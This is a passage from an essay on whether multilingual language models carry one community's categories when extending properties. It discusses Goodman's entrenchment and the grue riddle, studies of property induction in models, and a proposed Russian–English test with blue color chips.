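| An example from outside the group | Flies have it, so bees do | Flies and orangutans have it, so bees do | Agreed for birds and vehicles, unclear for mammals | Disagreed in all three domains |

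GPT-4 mostly followed the human pattern, while GPT-3.5 often seemed to respond to the order in which the arguments appeared. GPT-4 differed from people on the orangutan example. Many people take the extra animal as a sign that the property has nothing to do with being an insect, so it weakens the case for bees. GPT-4 tended to reason that more examples always make a conclusion stronger. Han and colleagues used the March 2023 version of GPT-4, so newer models may do better.

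A preference for sparrows over geese could come from similarity alone. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024) tried to separate similarity from category membership in four models and found that both affected whether a model extended a property from a category to its members.

These experiments used real animals and objects, which the models had already read a great deal about. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) avoided that prior knowledge by inventing eight things, with names such as *bisder* and *ruper*, and arranging them in a hidden family tree. The tree had two groups of four, each split into two pairs. Things in the same group shared some invented properties, and things in the same pair shared more. The researchers trained small models on ordinary text mixed with sentences stating these properties, which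 made up 2 to 4 percent of the total. No sentence mentioned the groups.

One thing in a pair had an extra property, which the training text never mentioned for its partner. The models still gave the partner a higher probability of having that property than of having properties that belonged to things outside the pair. This difference disappeared when Sobotka and colleagues left the shared properties out of the training text. They also recovered the whole tree from one model, and nearly all of it from another, by grouping the vectors for the eight names.

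Predicting the next word is enough for a model to acquire categories and to extend new properties within them. This counts against the view that a model has no categories to project, at least as a claim about behavior. It also doesn't fit neatly with Goodman, because the categories in this experiment had no names and nobody had ever used them to predict anything. The models relied on which properties occurred together in the text, and they gradually lost the pattern when the facts stopped appearing in the training text, whereas a Goodmanian record of past projections can never shrink.

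Two further results suggest what might happen when communities categorize things differently. In one experiment, Sobotka and colleagues taught a model one tree and then a conflicting tree with the same eight names. The old grouping faded, but the model learned the new one less well than a model that had never seen the old one. This suggests that a multilingual model might favor the categories it learns first, or perhaps the most common ones. In another experiment, a model trained on one grouping then read a prompt whose facts implied a different one. After a few repetitions of those facts, it extended the new property according to the prompt's grouping. If the language of a prompt can have the same effect as those facts, a multilingual model would favor the categories of that language.

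A multilingual model is trained on conflicting categories at the same time, and the language of each sentence indicates which set applies. With the same amount of training text, larger models had a weaker tendency to extend a property from one member of a category to others, possibly because they memorized individual facts faster. The largest had only 7 billion parameters, so it is hard to tell whether the same is true of the leading models.

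None of these studies compared languages. Han and colleagues worked in English, and Sobotka and colleagues used English sentences with English-like invented names. No one yet seems to have taught a model a new property and then checked whether the language changes how far the model extends it. Sobotka and colleagues' method would suit such an experiment well. Researchers could state facts that imply one grouping in English and facts that imply another in Russian, then ask about an untaught property in both languages.

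### One learner with several records of use

Goodman connected entrenchment with natural kinds, remarking that "the entrenchment of classes is some measure for their genuineness as kinds" (quoted in Mueller 1995, *Natural Kinds and Projectible Predicates*). On this view, a learner who inherits several records of use may inherit several measures of which kinds are genuine, which raises the question of how the learner should combine them.

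When two words have the same extension, their records add up, even across languages. If English speakers have made 900 predictions with *five* and Spanish speakers have made 100 with *cinco*, each word has a record of 1,000.

In *Projection, Entrenchment, and Causation*, Bayne (2017) objects to this sharing. He invents the word *geen* for things that are green if examined before *t* and green if not. *Geen* is true of exactly the green things, so Goodman's rule makes the two words equally entrenched. Bayne thinks "all emeralds are green" is still more like a law of nature than "all emeralds are geen". If he were right, translations with the same extension wouldn't automatically deserve the same trust. But the two hypotheses make the same prediction about every emerald, so it is hard to see what someone who relied on *geen* would get wrong. The objection is stronger as a claim about psychology.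 A model might extend a property further when the prompt says *green* than when it says *vert*, even if it had learned that the words apply to the same things.

Most color words overlap only partly, and in those cases the rule allows no sharing. Giving *xanh* and *green* each some of the other's record, in proportion to their overlap, would admit *grue* again, though such partial credit would seem reasonable. Suppose there are 1,000 green things and 1,000 blue things, people examine 900 of each before *t*, and *xanh* covers all 2,000.

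| Predicate | Things it is true of | Shared with *green* | True of it or *green* | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *xanh* | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50 percent |
| *grue* | 1,000 | 900 | 1,100 | 82 percent |

*Grue* would inherit more of the record of *green* than an ordinary Vietnamese word would. *Green* would still have an advantage, but a much smaller one than Goodman relied on, and it would shrink further if people examined more of the things before *t*. His strict requirement of identical extensions excludes *grue*, but it also separates *green* from nearly all its approximate translations.

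If we instead counted everything a prediction implies, English predictions could support the Vietnamese word, since predicting that a leaf will be green implies that it will be *xanh*. But every prediction about any color would then also support *colored*, making it better entrenched than any word for a particular color. Goodman's method for new terms, which lets them inherit entrenchment from a more general predicate, doesn't settle the matter either. *Green*, *xanh* and *wor* could all inherit from something like "color with a common name", but they would inherit equally.

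Dorst finds a deeper difficulty, which affects even seemingly exact translations. He compares Goodman's riddle with a puzzle that Saul Kripke drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose that somebody has never added numbers as large as 57. Every sum she has done fits both addition and "quaddition", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Her past answers don't make it true that she meant addition rather than quaddition by "plus", and if she appeals to a rule, the same doubt arises about the words in the rule.

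The same doubt applies to *green*. Everything anyone called green before *t* was both green and grue, so the word's history shows people projecting green rather than grue only if we already know that the word meant green. Dorst concludes that entrenchment can't be the simpler notion, because facts about it are no easier to know than facts about which classes matter in nature.

A text-trained model faces an everyday version of this problem. Its training text contains a finite number of sentences with *green* and *vert*, and few of them concern shades near the boundary. The sentences may fit several slightly different extensions, and speakers of each language also disagree about these shades. The model can learn that the words are close, but probably not that they are identical, which Goodman's rule requires.

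His theory therefore doesn't settle which community's categories to choose for a model, just as it didn't settle the choice for speakers of English and Berinmo. Pooling all of a model's training text would favor English, while keeping a separate record for each language would favor the language of the prompt. Accepting only categories that cover the same things in every language would leave many number words but few color words.

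### A test with three blue chips

An experiment on projection could distinguish between most of the five answers. It would use three color chips that English speakers all call blue. The first is a light blue on the *goluboy* side of the boundary between *goluboy* and *siniy*. The other two are the same CIELAB distance from the first, but one is *goluboy* and the other is *siniy*. The experimenter would tell the model that the pigment in the first chip has some invented property, then ask how likely each of the other two pigments is to have it. The experimenter would run this test in both Russian and English, using the same chips.

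A theory that Han and colleagues use, the similarity-coverage model, suggests what kind of difference to look for. Psychologists led by Daniel Osherson proposed it in 1990. It rates an argument by two things:

strength = *a* × similarity + (1 − *a*) × coverage

Similarity is how alike the example and the new case are. Coverage is how similar the example is, on average, to the members of the smallest category that includes both it and the new case. The weight *a* lies between 0 and 1. The theory explains the orangutan example. Adding an orangutan to the flies widens the smallest category from insects to animals, and most animals are not much like a fly or an orangutan.

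The smallest category that includes a pair of color chips may depend on the language. Suppose that *a* is 0.5, that the first chip has a similarity of 0.6 to each of the others, and that its coverage is 0.7 for *goluboy*, 0.5 for *blue* and 0.2 for all colors together. In English, *blue* includes both pairs, so both arguments have a strength of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.55. In Russian, *goluboy* includes the pair on the same side of the boundary, so that argument has a strength of 0.65. No single Russian color word includes the pair across the boundary, so the smallest category is all colors and the strength is 0.40.

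If we treat these strengths as percentages, the five answers make the following predictions for a model trained mostly on English.

| Whose categories the model carries | Russian, same side | Russian, across | English, same side | English, across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers of the dominant language | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Speakers of the prompt language | 65 | 40 | 55 | 55 |
| A blend of people who write online | 65 | 55 | 65 | 55 |
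| Every community | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| No community | No stable pattern | No stable pattern | No stable pattern | No stable pattern |

The row for the online blend is based on the assumption that these writers have separate categories such as *sky blue* and *navy* within a wider *blue*, and that the model uses them in every language. The row for every community is based on the assumption that only similarity counts. If a model has no categories of its own, its answers should shift as much with the choice of invented property, or with the order of the chips, as with the language. In its strict form, though, the claim that a model has no categories of its own is about what counts as a projection, and no result could refute it.

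The important figure is how much more often the model prefers the same-side chip in Russian than in English. The exact percentages mean little, but comparing the two languages cancels out anything about the chips that affects both equally, such as the unevenness of CIELAB in the blues. Only the prompt-language answer predicts a difference, here 25 points. With 400 separate yes-or-no answers for each of the four combinations of chip and language, chance would typically shift the result by about 5 points, so a 25-point difference would be easy to see. Researchers could collect 400 answers per combination by asking about 10 invented properties for each of 40 sets of chips, though repeated questions about the same chips would make the result somewhat less certain.

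The blue test can't distinguish English categories from a core that every community shares, since both predict equal answers for the two chips. Testing the green–blue boundary in Vietnamese and English could help. A model with English categories should favor the same-side chip even in Vietnamese, where both chips are *xanh*, while a model that relies only on shared similarities should favor neither chip in either language. But if the shared core includes the division between green and blue found in babies, both explanations again predict the same result. Repeating the blue test on a model trained mostly on Russian would give a cleaner comparison. If the dominant training language determines the model's categories, this model should favor the *goluboy* chip even when the question is in English.

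The questions would need careful wording. In *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026) tested models that accept images. They told the models that "all bears", "bears" or "some bears" had an invented property, then asked about a particular bear. The two models that passed the preliminary tests extended the property most readily after "all bears" and least readily after "some bears", as children do from the age of four. A translation that turned "this blue pigment" into something closer to "blue pigments" could therefore create a false difference between the languages. Referring to a single numbered chip in both languages would be safer.

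The prompts should also identify the chips by numbers or images and avoid color words, which would reveal the categories. Researchers should place the boundary using the model's Russian naming map as well as people's, because GPT-4 seemed to start *siniy* at a darker shade than Russian speakers do. Otherwise both comparison chips might fall in the model's *goluboy* category.

To tell whether a multilingual model applies English color categories in Russian, researchers would have to give Russian and English speakers the same test. No experiment has yet established that Russian speakers extend a new property from *goluboy* (light blue) to *siniy* (dark blue) less readily than English speakers do. If they don't, a model that treats light and dark blue chips alike in Russian would accurately reflect its Russian sources.
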